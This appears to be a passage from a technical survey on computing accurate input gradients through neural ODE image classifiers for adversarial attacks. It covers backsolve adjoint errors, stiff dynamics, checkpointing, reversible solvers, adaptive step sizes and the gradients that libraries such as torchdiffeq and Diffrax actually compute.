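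Expanding directions cause less trouble for an attacker than contracting ones. *On Neural Differential Equations* notes that in these directions errors grow in the forward solve rather than the backward one. But the attacker wants the path that the deployed solver took, errors included, and a backward solve from its end state converges toward that path.

The instability affects the state but not the adjoint vector. For dz/dt = −λz, the adjoint vector shrinks from a(T) to e^(−λT) · a(T) as the solver moves backward, just as a disturbance of the state shrinks going forward. The same thesis shows that when the program stores the forward path, the adjoint equation solved backward is as stable as the state equation solved forward. *Greed is Good* (2025), a paper on guided image generation, says that the adjoint state has stability problems similar to those of the reversed state, which is incorrect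 for a contracting ODE with a stored path.

### An example that loses the path completely

The linear equation above is a forgiving test, because its state settles at 0, where floating-point numbers are extremely dense. A state that settles anywhere else loses its distance from equilibrium much sooner. Take

dz/dt = 20z(1 − z), z(0) = 0.1, T = 1.

The solution rises from 0.1 and levels off at 1. The ratio z/(1 − z) starts at 1/9 and grows by a factor of e²⁰, to about 5.4 × 10⁷, so z(T) falls short of 1 by only 1.9 × 10⁻⁸. Neighboring 32-bit numbers just below 1 are 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so z(T) rounds to 1.

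Suppose the program stores this rounded value and starts the backward solve from it. The slope at z = 1 is zero, so the state stays at 1 all the way back to time 0. The Jacobian, 20(1 − 2z), should change from −20 to +16 along the way, but the backward solve uses −20 throughout. It therefore gives

∂z(T)/∂z(0) = e⁻²⁰ ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁹.

For a one-dimensional ODE without explicit time dependence, the exact derivative is the final slope divided by the initial slope:

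z(T)(1 − z(T)) / [z(0)(1 − z(0))] ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ / 0.09 ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁷.

The backsolve gradient is too small by a factor of 100. The discrete gradient of an accurate forward solve, such as 100 steps of fourth-order Runge-Kutta in 64-bit arithmetic, is close to the exact value.

By itself, this error wouldn't stop PGD. In one dimension, the adjoint equation multiplies a(T) by the exponential of an integral. This factor is positive whatever states the backward solve passes through, so the error doesn't change the gradient's sign, which is all that ℓ∞ PGD uses.

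With more features, however, the size of each error matters. Add a second feature that obeys the same equation but starts at 0.5. Its exact derivative is 4e⁻²⁰, compared with 100e⁻²⁰ for the first. The backsolve adjoint gives e⁻²⁰ for both, because both end states round to 1. Now suppose that brightening a certain pixel raises the first feature by one unit and lowers the second by two, and that the loss rises equally with either output. The exact and backsolve gradients for that pixel are

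exact: (100 − 2 · 4) e⁻²⁰ = 92e⁻²⁰

backsolve: (1 − 2 · 1) e⁻²⁰ = −e⁻²⁰.

PGD moves this pixel the wrong way. In a convolutional feature extractor, each pixel feeds many features, so errors of different sizes in the gradients for those features can easily reverse the sign of the pixel's gradient. If the features also interact inside the ODE, wrong Jacobians can reverse signs before the gradient reaches the extractor.

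### How far precision and tolerance help

An end-state error of ε grows to about ε · e^(λT), so the path is lost when λT reaches ln(1/ε):

| Source of the end-state error | Size ε | λT at which the path is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Loose solver tolerance | 10⁻³ | 6.9 |
| Tight solver tolerance | 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 |
| 32-bit rounding near 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 17.3 |
| 64-bit rounding near 1 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 37.4 |

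Making the error ten times smaller raises the tolerable λT by only 2.3. Changing from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic raises it by about 20, but only if the solver is accurate enough to use the extra digits.

The example above has λT = 20, so 64-bit rounding leaves the path recoverable, but ordinary solver errors do not. Suppose the forward solver ends at 0.999999. An exact backward solve from there reaches 0.002 instead of 0.1 and gives a derivative of 4.9 × 10⁻⁴, about 2,400 times the exact solution's derivative. If the forward solver overshoots to 1.000001 instead, the backward solution diverges at about t = 0.31 and never reaches time 0. An error of one part in a million may thus make the gradient far too small, far too large or missing.

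For dz/dt = −100z, Gholami and colleagues report that the forward and backward passes need about 200,000 steps to be accurate to 1%. That is about what a first-order method requires. Fourth-order Runge-Kutta needs only about 270 fixed steps to recover the starting state to within 1%, as multiplying out its forward and backward steps shows. For dz/dt = −10,000z, however, they found reversal impossible in 64-bit arithmetic. The end state, e^(−10,000), is smaller than the smallest positive number that 64-bit arithmetic can represent, so it becomes zero and no backward method can recover the starting state.

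### Stiff neural ODEs

An ODE is stiff when its state contracts quickly in some directions and moves slowly in others. For dz/dt = −λz, each Euler step of size h multiplies the state by 1 − hλ, which stays between −1 and 1 only if h < 2/λ. With λ = 1,000, the solution is nearly zero by t = 0.01, but the solver must still keep its steps below 0.002 for the rest of the solve. Researchers disagree on how to define stiffness. Kim and colleagues discuss an index based on the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, but it fails on the best-known stiff test problem, which has two zero eigenvalues. They also quote the working definition that "stiff equations are problems for which explicit methods don't work".

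Implicit methods remove the limit on the step size. Implicit Euler uses the slope at the end of the step,

zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + h · f(zₖ₊₁),

and multiplies the state by 1/(1 + hλ), which is below 1 for any h. The price is a nonlinear equation at each step, usually solved by Newton's method, with a cost that grows as the cube of the state's dimension if the program factorizes a dense matrix. Zhang, Liu and Maulik (2025), in *Semi-Implicit Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, reduce this cost by treating only a linear part of f implicitly. On a graph classification model, a fourth-order explicit method needed steps of 0.005 and 43,908 evaluations of the network per training epoch. A second-order semi-implicit method took steps of 1 and needed 114.

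An implicit solver can still have an exact discrete gradient. For implicit Euler, the backward recurrence is

(I − hJₖ₊₁)ᵀ aₖ = aₖ₊₁,

so each step back requires one linear solve with the transposed matrix. Zhang and colleagues derive the corresponding recurrence for their own solver.

Implicit methods don't fix the backsolve adjoint. A stiff contracting equation becomes unstable when solved backward in time, and an accurate solver has to follow the growth. An implicit solver with large steps may instead suppress it, producing a backward path that looks stable but is wrong. If hλ = 10, the exact backward step multiplies the state by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, whereas implicit Euler multiplies it by 1/(1 − 10), or about −0.11.

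Kim and colleagues measured the reconstruction error on Robertson's problem, the stiff test problem with the zero eigenvalues. It describes three reacting chemicals whose rate constants range from 0.04 to 3 × 10⁷. They solved it forward and backward with an implicit solver designed for stiff equations. The error was 72% at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, 38% at 10⁻⁷ and 5% at 10⁻⁸. It reached 0.1% only at tolerances below 10⁻¹⁰, which is finer than 32-bit arithmetic can resolve.

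The solver failed near the start at every tolerance from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁴ when the backward solve included the adjoint equation. The failure was traced to one chemical whose concentration was wrong by about 10⁻¹⁰. The Jacobian multiplies this concentration by 6 × 10⁷, so the small error in the state caused a serious error in the gradient. Two methods that don't reverse the ODE, a continuous adjoint with stored states and the discrete gradient, succeeded at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and agreed to at least three digits.

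In *Physics-Informed Neural ODEs with Scale-Aware Residuals for Learning Stiff Biophysical Dynamics* (2025), Kainth, Joshi and colleagues trained neural ODEs on the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a stiff model of a firing neuron. They computed gradients with a method from Kim and colleagues that reads the states from the stored forward solution instead of reversing the ODE. *Weight-Parameterization in Continuous Time Deep Neural Networks for Surrogate Modeling* (2025) explains that reversing time flips the signs of the eigenvalues and can make the backward pass unstable. Recomputing each segment forward from a checkpoint avoids this problem.

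Other research tries to make the model itself less stiff. To train on Robertson's problem, Kim and colleagues needed stable gradients and also had to rescale the network's outputs and the loss for each chemical. Zhang and Zhao combined scaled input data with an implicit solver and its discrete adjoint. *Structure-Preserving Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Stiff Systems* (2025) learns new coordinates in which a linear operator captures the stiffness. These methods help whoever trains the model, but an attacker has to differentiate whatever dynamics and solver the finished classifier uses.

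### How often it matters in practice

The best-known training comparison on images doesn't isolate the effect of reconstruction error. Zhuang and colleagues trained the same neural ODE on CIFAR-10 with three gradient methods. Test error was 9.8% with the backsolve adjoint and about 5% with their stored-path method. Ordinary backpropagation through the solver, like the stored-path method, has no reconstruction error, but its test error was 9.3%. They attribute this to the extra depth added by also differentiating the step-size search. The runs differed in other ways too. Their own method used a lower-order solver with a much looser tolerance, and ordinary backpropagation used smaller batches. The backsolve adjoint did diverge in training when they tried it at that looser tolerance.

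*On Neural Differential Equations* describes these dangers but says that backsolve adjoints often work without special care. Practitioners usually judge them by whether training seems to be going well. That is a reasonable test for training, because a bad gradient shows up in the loss on real data. An attacker can't rely on a similar test, because a stalled attack looks the same whether the gradient is wrong or the model is robust.

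### Leaving out the parameter gradient

An attack needs only the gradient with respect to the input. Software written for training usually computes the parameter gradient too, by adding one channel per parameter to the backward solve. The adjoint vector doesn't depend on these channels, but they can still change the input gradient because the adaptive solver uses all the channels to choose its steps.

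Kidger, Chen and Lyons (2020) explain in *Hey, that's not an ODE* why the solver rejects backward steps that are accurate enough for the state and the adjoint vector. The parameter channels start at zero at time T, so the solver judges their errors against a tiny scale. The error ratio then easily exceeds 1, which triggers a rejection. They propose a seminorm, a measure of size that gives the parameter channels zero weight. With d state variables and p parameters, this reduces the number of channels that can cause a rejection from 1 + 2d + p to 1 + 2d.

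On a double-pendulum model with 509,108 parameters, the seminorm cut network evaluations in the backward pass by 43%, and the solver rejected almost no steps. For image-generating models, which have thousands of state variables, it cut them by only 7% to 14%. Image classifiers with large feature maps probably resemble these models more than they resemble the pendulum model.

An attacker can omit the parameter channels. This saves even more computation with an implicit solver, because the combined backward solve scales as (k + m)³ for k states and m parameters, according to Kim and colleagues, and only k³ remains without the parameters. But the unnecessary rejections also forced smaller steps, which may have made the input gradient more accurate, so an evaluator who drops the parameter channels and keeps the old tolerance can get a worse attack gradient. A seminorm also doesn't fix reconstruction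 error, because an unstable backward solve stays unstable whichever channels control its steps.

### Wrong gradients and vanishing gradients

In the example with z(0) = 0.1, the exact derivative was only 2.1 × 10⁻⁷. Backpropagating through the solver corrects the factor-of-100 error, but the gradient stays tiny because the model shrinks small changes that much.

Fronk and Petzold (2025), in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem for Stiff Neural Differential Equations*, study the same effect in training. For dz/dt = −λz, let x = −hλ and let R(x) be the factor by which one solver step multiplies the state. A solver is A-stable if |R(x)| ≤ 1 whenever x has a nonpositive real part, and L-stable if R(x) also tends to 0 as |x| grows. They prove that for any A-stable one-step method

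|R′(x)| ≤ 1/(−Re x),

so the sensitivity to a parameter that controls a fast-decaying direction must vanish as stiffness grows. For most of the methods they examined, it falls as 1/|x|². They also point out that the exact solution has the same problem in a more extreme form, since its sensitivity decays exponentially.

The theorem concerns parameters, so it doesn't directly limit an attack. The input gradient depends on R(x) itself, which can vary greatly between solvers. Over one step with hλ = 100, the exact ODE multiplies a disturbance by e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Implicit Euler, which is L-stable, multiplies it by 1/101. The trapezoid rule, which is A-stable but not L-stable, multiplies it by −98/102, so 96% of the disturbance survives with its sign reversed. An accurate adjoint gradient would suggest that the input has no influence, while the discrete gradient would show that the deployed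 classifier is still sensitive to it.

If the discrete gradient is also tiny, no other method of differentiation will make it larger. The attack can still work, because PGD uses only the sign of each component, so 10⁻⁷ works as well as 10 if the sign is right. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, a component that shrinks by e^(−λT) becomes zero once λT passes about 100, and PGD then stops changing that pixel. Multiplying the loss by a large constant before the backward pass can delay this.

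A more serious difficulty is that a correct gradient describes only very small changes to the input. Consider

dz/dt = 20z(1 − z²), T = 1,

where positive starting points go to 1 and negative ones to −1, and let the classifier's answer depend on which. At z(0) = 0.1 the derivative of the end state is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, yet lowering the start by 0.11 flips the answer. Now suppose the loss also depends slightly on a second feature, one that can't change the answer and shrinks only by e⁻⁵, to 0.7% of its initial size. For any pixel that feeds both features, the second one almost always determines the sign of the gradient. PGD then spends its budget on the harmless feature, following a gradient that is correct in every digit, while an adversarial example lies within reach. To find it, the attacker has to change the loss or the starting point, or search without gradients.

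## Backpropagating through the solver within a memory budget

Backpropagation through the solver uses the states of the forward solve, so it avoids the backward reconstruction that fails on contracting dynamics. But it needs the intermediate results inside f at every step. A program can store all of them, recompute them from checkpoints, or use a solver whose steps have an exact inverse. Each option can give the discrete gradient, but they differ in how much memory and computation they need.

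### Full storage and checkpointing

Suppose the state of an ODE layer is a feature map with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values, which takes 0.25 MiB in 32-bit precision. Let f have ten layers that each keep one state-sized activation for the backward pass, so one evaluation of f takes 2.5 MiB. The deployed solver, Dormand-Prince, evaluates f six times per step. On a given image, it accepts 100 steps and rejects 20.

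Full storage keeps the activations of every accepted step, which takes 100 × 6 × 2.5 = 1,500 MiB for one image and about 47 GiB for a batch of 32. The gradient passes back through 6,000 layers. If the rejected attempts also stay in the computation graph, the figures rise to 1,800 MiB per image and 7,200 layers.

An attacker often has enough memory to backpropagate through the solver when someone training the model doesn't, because an attack works with any batch size, even a single image. The attack also needs no weight gradients. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) notes that a backward pass for the input alone takes less compute. It can also save memory, since a linear or convolutional layer needs its stored input only for the weight gradient.

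Uniform checkpointing stores the state at regular intervals. The backward pass takes the last segment first, reruns it from its checkpoint with full storage, backpropagates through it, frees the memory and moves to the segment before. With a checkpoint every k steps, the example needs

(100/k) · 0.25 + 15k MiB,

where 15 MiB is the graph of one step. For k = 10 this is 152.5 MiB, and for k = 1 it is 40 MiB. Wider spacing saves no computation either, because every step runs again whatever the spacing. It pays only when the steps are so numerous that the states themselves fill the memory.

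The adaptive checkpoint adjoint, or ACA, is the k = 1 scheme for adaptive solvers. Zhuang and colleagues describe it in two passes:

1. In the forward pass, ACA runs the adaptive solver, keeps the accepted times and states, and deletes all computation graphs, including those of rejected attempts.
2. In the backward pass, it goes from the last step to the first. It reruns each step from its stored state with its stored step size, backpropagates through that one step, and deletes the graph.

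Their pseudocode updates the adjoint vector by a "discretization" of the adjoint equation, which could mean an index-shifted adjoint gradient. But according to Zhang and Zhao, the released code backpropagates through each step, so it gives the discrete gradient with step sizes held constant. They also found that the code makes an extra forward pass before it recomputes the steps.

Recursive checkpointing uses fewer checkpoints and more recomputation. It places its checkpoints unevenly and reuses each one after the backward pass has moved beyond it. If the number of steps N is known in advance, a binomial formula gives the minimum amount of recomputation. Zhang and Zhao state it for c checkpoints that each hold a state and its Runge-Kutta slopes. The number of extra forward steps is

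(t − 1)N − C(c + t, t − 1) + 1,

where C(a, b) is the binomial coefficient and t is the integer for which C(c + t − 1, t − 1) < N ≤ C(c + t, t). With N = 100 and c = 10, t is 3 and the solver repeats 200 − 78 + 1 = 123 steps. With five checkpoints it repeats 217.

The number of steps N that an adaptive solver takes is unknown until it finishes, so it needs an online checkpointing algorithm, which rearranges the checkpoints as the solver runs. *Efficient, Accurate and Stable Gradients for Neural ODEs* (McCallum and Foster, 2024) gives the running time of the usual online algorithm as on the order of N log N, with about √N checkpoints. An attacker can instead run the solver once to count the steps, then use the binomial schedule.

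The symplectic adjoint method reduces the other part of ACA's memory use, the graph of one whole step. It solves the adjoint equation with the scheme that forms a symplectic pair with the forward method. *Symplectic Adjoint Method for Exact Gradient of Neural ODE with Minimal Memory* (Matsubara, Miyatake and Yaguchi, 2021) uses a modified formula that also covers Dormand-Prince, despite its zero weight. The method stores every accepted state. In the backward pass, it recomputes the trial points of one step, then rebuilds the graph of f at one trial point at a time. Memory therefore grows with the number of steps plus the size of f, whereas ACA has to hold the graphs of all six evaluations in a step at once.

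For the example, counting a backward pass through f as one evaluation, the costs are:

| Method | Held in memory | Memory per image | Evaluations of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full storage | activations of 100 steps | 1,500 MiB | 1,320 |
| Uniform, every tenth state | 10 states, activations of 10 steps | 152.5 MiB | 1,920 |
| ACA | 100 states, activations of 1 step | 40 MiB | 1,920 |
| Symplectic adjoint | 100 states, 6 trial points, activations of 1 evaluation | 29 MiB | 2,520 |
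| Recursive, 10 checkpoints | 10 states with their slopes, activations of 1 evaluation | 20 MiB | 2,658 |

The depth is 6,000 layers in every row because all of these methods apply the same chain rule to the same accepted steps. The table lists ACA at its minimum of one recomputation per step. Zhuang and colleagues count only m + 1 passes per accepted step for m attempts, but their backward phase includes both a forward and a backward pass, so the total should be m + 2, as Matsubara and colleagues count it.

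Zhang and Zhao measured the same pattern. On a six-dimensional density-estimation data set, with ten Dormand-Prince steps, full storage used 13.7 GB and took 0.98 seconds per training iteration. ACA used 2.1 GB and took 1.82 seconds. Their system, PNODE, which stores the slopes and backpropagates through one evaluation of f at a time, used 2.2 GB and took 1.33 seconds. On a 63-dimensional data set, full storage exceeded the GPU's 32 GB, ACA needed 16.7 GB and PNODE needed 5.3 GB. The backsolve adjoint, whose gradient is inexact, needed 4.0 GB, only 1.3 GB less than PNODE, and was less than 1% faster.

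Gholami and colleagues' ANODE also ran out of memory on the larger data set. Matsubara and colleagues say that ANODE stores every step, while Zhang and Zhao say it stores only the input of each ODE layer and then reruns the whole layer with full storage. The memory failure fits the second description.

### Reversible solvers

Each step of a reversible solver has an exact algebraic inverse, so the program can discard the forward path and recover it from the end state. The backsolve adjoint instead runs an ordinary solver backward, which produces a path that differs from the forward one.

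The solver in Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues (2021), in *MALI*, is the asynchronous leapfrog method. It carries a velocity v alongside the state z, starting from v₀ = f(z₀, 0). One step of size h computes

k = zₙ + (h/2)vₙ

u = f(k, tₙ + h/2)

vₙ₊₁ = 2u − vₙ

zₙ₊₁ = k + (h/2)vₙ₊₁.

The inverse starts from zₙ₊₁ and vₙ₊₁ and finds the same midpoint:

k = zₙ₊₁ − (h/2)vₙ₊₁

u = f(k, tₙ + h/2)

vₙ = 2u − vₙ₊₁

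zₙ = k − (h/2)vₙ.

For dz/dt = −z with z₀ = 1 and h = 0.5, the forward step gives k = 0.75, u = −0.75, v₁ = −0.5 and z₁ = 0.625. The inverse step recovers k = 0.75, v₀ = −1 and z₀ = 1. An ordinary midpoint step evaluates f at zₙ instead of carrying vₙ along, and has no such explicit inverse.

MALI keeps only the final z and v and the list of accepted times. In the backward pass, it inverts one step at a time, reruns that step to build a graph, and backpropagates through it. Leapfrog evaluates f once per step but is only second-order, so it typically needs many more steps than Dormand-Prince. If it took 600 steps in the example, with the same share of rejections, it would use about 3 MiB and 2,520 evaluations, and the depth would still be 6,000 layers.

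Contraction is difficult for an exactly invertible step because the step can't discard information, so if the state shrinks, something else has to grow. For dz/dt = −az, multiplying out the leapfrog step shows that it preserves area in the (z, v) plane, so when one combination of z and v decays, another grows with alternating sign. In the MALI paper, Zhuang and colleagues prove that the method's stability region is empty, but they argue that stability concerns infinitely long solves and that leapfrog performs well over a bounded time. Under strong contraction, leapfrog fails even over a bounded time. With a = 20, z₀ = 1, T = 1 and 100 steps, the leapfrog solve ends near −41,000, while the exact answer is 2 × 10⁻⁹.

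The solver also has a damped version, which replaces the velocity update with vₙ₊₁ = vₙ + 2η(u − vₙ) for some η between 0 and 1. Damping makes the solver stable for some step sizes. But the inverse divides by 1 − 2η, so it doesn't exist at η = 0.5. For other values of η, the divisor is smaller than 1 in magnitude, so rounding errors can grow during the backward pass.

McCallum and Foster can make any one-step method reversible. If the base method adds Ψₕ(t, y) to the state, their solver keeps two copies, y and z, and computes

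yₙ₊₁ = λyₙ + (1 − λ)zₙ + Ψₕ(tₙ, zₙ)

zₙ₊₁ = zₙ − Ψ₋ₕ(tₙ₊₁, yₙ₊₁),

with a coupling parameter λ that they recommend setting between 0.99 and 0.999. The solver inherits the order of the base method and its error estimate, so it can choose its steps adaptively. The forward solve costs twice as much, but in a test on an equation for white dwarf stars, training with a reversible fourth-order method took 2.2 minutes. Recursive checkpointing took 4.95 minutes with 44 checkpoints and 254 minutes with two, which is the reversible solver's memory use.

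Unlike leapfrog, this solver has a nonempty stability region, but the region is small. With Euler's method as the base, the solver is stable on dz/dt = −az only if ha < 1 − λ. For a = 20, T = 1 and λ = 0.99, it needs more than 2,000 steps, while ordinary Euler needs more than 10. Using fourth-order Runge-Kutta as the base hardly changes the limit. Stability also makes reconstruction less accurate, because the inverse of a contracting step amplifies rounding error. Reversibility removes the solver's truncation error from the reconstruction, but 32-bit rounding still limits reconstruction to a contraction rate times T of about 17.

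Work from 2025 and 2026 extends the range of reversible solvers without removing this limit. *Rex* (2025) introduces a family of reversible exponential Runge-Kutta solvers for ordinary and stochastic differential equations, and notes that only a few such solvers existed before. *Greed is Good* states that the earlier reversible Heun method is stable only for bounded, purely oscillating motion, and recommends ordinary backpropagation when memory allows. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) applies reversibility to networks that iterate toward a fixed point.

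*Unlocked Backpropagation using Wave Scattering* (2026) instead restricts the model to dynamics that preserve the length of an augmented state vector. Over 1,600 steps in eight dimensions, the method used 27.3 KB of memory, compared with 14.07 MB for stored backpropagation, and had a relative gradient error of 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁴. Dynamics that preserve length can't contract every direction, so this approach doesn't suit defenses that rely on contraction.

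An attacker usually has little control over which solver the classifier uses. MALI gives the classifier's discrete gradient if the classifier predicts with leapfrog, but if it predicts with Dormand-Prince, MALI gives a surrogate gradient, meaning the gradient of a different program. Even with the same solver, changing the step size can change the predictions substantially. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, a neural ODE trained with MALI had an accuracy of 42.3% when tested with steps of 1 and 70.2% with steps of 0.15.

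### When recomputation gives the exact gradient

Checkpointing affects only where the states come from. The gradient is exact up to rounding if the replay repeats the forward computation, which requires four things to match:

- The replay must read its step sizes from a stored list. An adaptive solver restarted at a checkpoint can choose different steps, because it has lost the step-size history it had there.
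- Any random numbers, such as dropout masks or injected noise, must be the same ones. Checkpointed attacks on diffusion-based defenses face this problem too.
- Layers must be in the same mode. Batch normalization in training mode uses statistics of the current batch and updates its running averages on every pass, so a replay can change the model it is differentiating.
- The arithmetic must have the same precision. A replay from a state stored in 16 bits starts at a slightly different point.

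Small rounding differences between two GPU runs are usually harmless if the steps are fixed. They matter more if the replay also reruns the step-size rule, because a tiny difference can turn an accepted step into a rejected one.

*GRADSOLVE* (Spurio Mancini, 2026) presents a library built around this separation. The library runs the adaptive solver once to record the accepted step sizes, then differentiates a replay with those steps fixed. When both used the same steps, its gradient agreed with that of Diffrax, a widely used JAX solver library, to 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵. On batches of a three-variable, non-stiff ODE, it was 5.6 to 14.1 times as fast as Diffrax, with a smaller speedup on larger batches. The speedup may not carry over to image classifiers, where evaluating f takes most of the computing time.

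An attacker can use the same method, but should record the steps again after every PGD update, because steps recorded on the original image give the gradient of a solver that never adapts to the perturbation. In one of Spurio Mancini's timings, recording took only 11% to 15% of the total time for one recording and one gradient.

Some methods called "checkpointing" do not repeat the forward steps. JuliaHub's *Direct Adjoint Sensitivities of Differential Equations* describes an option that starts a new forward solve at the nearest checkpoint, interpolates the solution, and evaluates the Jacobian on the interpolated curve. This limits reconstruction error but still solves the continuous adjoint equation, so it gives an adjoint gradient. It also introduces interpolation error and may use new step sizes.

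SciML's *Local Sensitivity Analysis (Automatic Differentiation)* describes another option, a backsolve adjoint that resets its state to stored forward values at checkpoints. If the forward solve contracts by a total factor of e²⁰ and the resets split it into ten equal segments, an error grows by a factor of only e², or about 7, between resets. The backward path stays close to the forward one, but the result is still an adjoint gradient.

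### Differentiating the step-size rule

With an adaptive solver, the accepted step sizes depend on the input. Write the end state as Ψ(x, h₁, …, h_N), where x is the input and each hₖ is itself a function of x. The full derivative is

dΨ/dx = ∂Ψ/∂x + Σₖ (∂Ψ/∂hₖ)(dhₖ/dx).

ACA treats the step sizes as constants, so it computes only the first term and omits the sum, which is the effect of the input on the steps.

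The sum is usually small because step sizes affect the answer only through the solver's error. If every step were exact, moving the boundary between two steps would not change the end state. A method of order p makes a local error of about Chᵖ⁺¹ in one step, so moving the boundary between steps of size h₁ and h₂ changes the result at the rate (p + 1)C(h₁ᵖ − h₂ᵖ). This rate is at most about p + 1 times the local error divided by the step size. The solver sets each step roughly in proportion to r^(−1/(p+1)), where r is the ratio of estimated error to tolerance, so a 1% change in r changes the step by about 1/(p + 1) percent. When the rate is multiplied by the change in step size, the factor p + 1 and the step size cancel, so each step contributes roughly one local error times the relative change in r, before later dynamics stretch or shrink it.

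A loose tolerance allows larger local errors, which makes the missing terms larger. Take dz/dt = −z with z(0) = 1 and T = 1, solved by Euler's method. The local error is about h²z/2. Suppose the solver chooses each step size h so that this error equals a tolerance τ, and shortens the last step to end at T. The exact derivative of the end state with respect to z(0) is 0.368.

| τ | Steps | Error in the output | Derivative with constant steps | Full derivative |
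|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.102 | 0.266 | 0.386 |
| 0.005 | 9 | 0.025 | 0.343 | 0.375 |

At both tolerances, the gap between the last two columns is close to the solver's total error. A small change to the input confirms that the full derivative is correct for the deployed program. At the looser tolerance, holding the steps constant understates this derivative by 31%.

The sign is still correct here, so PGD would be unaffected. But in a strongly contracting model, the first term may be as small as 10⁻⁷, while errors made in the last few steps have no time to shrink. A tolerance of 10⁻³ is then large compared with the gradient, and the missing terms can make up most of the full derivative.

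Neither version accounts for accept and reject decisions. Consider the same equation with τ = 0.08, but with the solve ending at T = 0.4 and a first trial step of 0.4. From z(0) = 1, the estimated error is exactly 0.08, so the solver accepts the step and returns 0.600. From z(0) = 1.001, the error slightly exceeds τ. If the solver retries with a step of 0.36 and then takes one of 0.04, it returns 0.615. The output jumps by about 0.015 for an input change of 0.001, which no gradient predicts. As Spurio Mancini notes, any differentiable solver returns a derivative for one sequence of decisions. The attacker therefore has to run each candidate image through the full adaptive solver, since a perturbation that works with fixed steps may fail there, or vice versa.

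Zhuang and colleagues argue against differentiating the step-size search. Each trial step size is a function of the one before, so if finding an acceptable step takes m attempts, backpropagating through all of them makes the graph m times as deep. Zhuang and colleagues warn that the gradient may vanish or explode because the chain of trial sizes lacks the skip connections that let gradients flow through a residual network.

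This argument is weak for vanishing gradients. The path through the accepted states remains in the graph, so if the gradient through the search vanishes, the result is just the constant-step gradient. Exploding gradients are more plausible. The rule divides by a power of the error estimate, so its derivative becomes large when that estimate is close to zero, unless the limit on step growth applies. Their CIFAR-10 comparison doesn't settle the question, because the runs also differed in solver, tolerance and batch size.

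There is little direct evidence on the size of the missing terms. In three parameter-fitting problems, Spurio Mancini found that gradients on the initial list of steps and on a fresh list differed in direction by at most 0.05° while the fit was still improving. But both gradients treated their steps as constants, so the comparison shows that the choice of list had little effect on the gradient and doesn't measure the missing terms. The solves were also accurate, with the end state changing by at most 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ between lists.

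Treating the step sizes as constants is a sensible default for an attack, because it avoids large derivatives from the step-size search and loses little at tight tolerances. If the tolerance is loose or the dynamics contract strongly, an attacker should also try the full derivative, which includes the derivatives of the step sizes.

### Steps that depend on the rest of the batch

Programs usually classify images in batches, and some solvers treat the whole batch as one large ODE. Lienen and Günnemann (2022), in *torchode*, note that the images then share one step size, one error estimate and one decision to accept or reject each step, so the effective tolerance for an image depends on the other images in its batch. They found this behavior in torchdiffeq, the best-known solver library for PyTorch, and in TorchDyn. Berry, Handley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating massive ensembles of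 ordinary differential equations*, still describe torchdiffeq this way.

Berry and colleagues say that the most demanding trajectory dictates the shared step size. That is roughly true when errors grow steeply with step size, but averaging over the batch can also hide one image's large error. torchdyn's source code computes a root mean square over the entire tensor. An image with an error eight times the tolerance would cause a rejection on its own, but in a batch of 64 the solver accepts the step if the other 63 errors are negligible, because √(8²/64) = 1.

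On a batch of van der Pol oscillators, shared stepping took up to four times as many steps as independent stepping. In two trained models, it had little effect on step counts and losses, probably because their trajectories were about equally stiff. Lienen and Günnemann suspect someone could construct a batch that maximizes the error on a chosen member, though they didn't try it.

When a classifier's solver uses the same steps for a whole batch, its output for each image depends on the other images in the batch. PGD perturbs all the images at once, so each image's steps change partly because of the others. Dropping images that the attack has already broken also changes the steps for the rest, as does using a smaller batch to save memory. An image broken in one batch may therefore be classified correctly in another. If the program also differentiates the step-size rule, the loss on one image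 has a gradient with respect to the other images. Solving each image with its own steps removes these effects, but it also changes the model if the deployed version shares steps.

### Implicit steps

Backpropagating through the Newton iterations of an implicit solver gives the derivative of what the program computed, but requires storing or recomputing those iterations. The transposed linear solve given earlier for implicit Euler avoids this. It comes from applying the implicit function theorem to the equation that the new state satisfies. Differentiating this way is the default in Optimistix, a JAX library for nonlinear equations, according to its *Adjoints* documentation.

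The theorem assumes that the iterations reached the solution. If Newton's method stops early under a loose tolerance, the program's output still depends on where the iterations started, and the theorem's gradient omits that dependence. An implicit solver's convergence tolerance therefore affects an attack much as the step-size tolerance does.

Rosenbrock methods, which suit stiff equations, solve a fixed number of linear systems per step instead of iterating. Each system contains the Jacobian of f, so the discrete gradient involves second derivatives of f. Automatic differentiation computes these if the program doesn't treat the Jacobian as a constant.

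Even a correct derivation can fail in floating point. The developers of aquakin, a small simulation library, report that backpropagating through a stiff implicit solve in Diffrax gave infinite or undefined values above a certain step size, although the true gradient was finite. The backward pass had multiplied very large stored slopes until the product exceeded the range of 64-bit numbers. The usual workaround is to cap the step size, but for an attacker this changes the deployed solver. Aquakin instead uses a hand-written backward recurrence, which leaves the solver unchanged.

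### What the libraries compute

The gradient an evaluator gets depends heavily on the library and the function called:

| Library and function | Gradient | Steps within a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Diffrax, default | discrete, with recursive checkpointing | separate for each image under JAX's batching transformation |
| torchdiffeq, odeint | discrete, with full storage | shared |
| torchdiffeq, odeint_adjoint | backsolve adjoint | shared |
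| torchode, AutoDiffAdjoint | discrete, with full storage | separate for each image |

Diffrax and torchode hold the step sizes constant, according to Spurio Mancini. If a user passes Diffrax a whole batch as a single state, the images in that batch also share steps. McCallum and Foster say that work to add their reversible solvers to Diffrax is ongoing. torchode's documentation recommends backpropagating through the solver whenever memory allows, and the library provides a backsolve adjoint for when memory runs out.

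In torchdiffeq, odeint and odeint_adjoint have nearly the same name and give the same predictions. Any standard attack on a model trained with odeint_adjoint will use the backsolve gradient unless the evaluator replaces the call. The default solver is Dormand-Prince with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁷ and an absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁹, according to torchode's guide to reproducing those defaults. At these settings the missing step-size terms should be small for most models, but many neural ODEs run with much looser tolerances.

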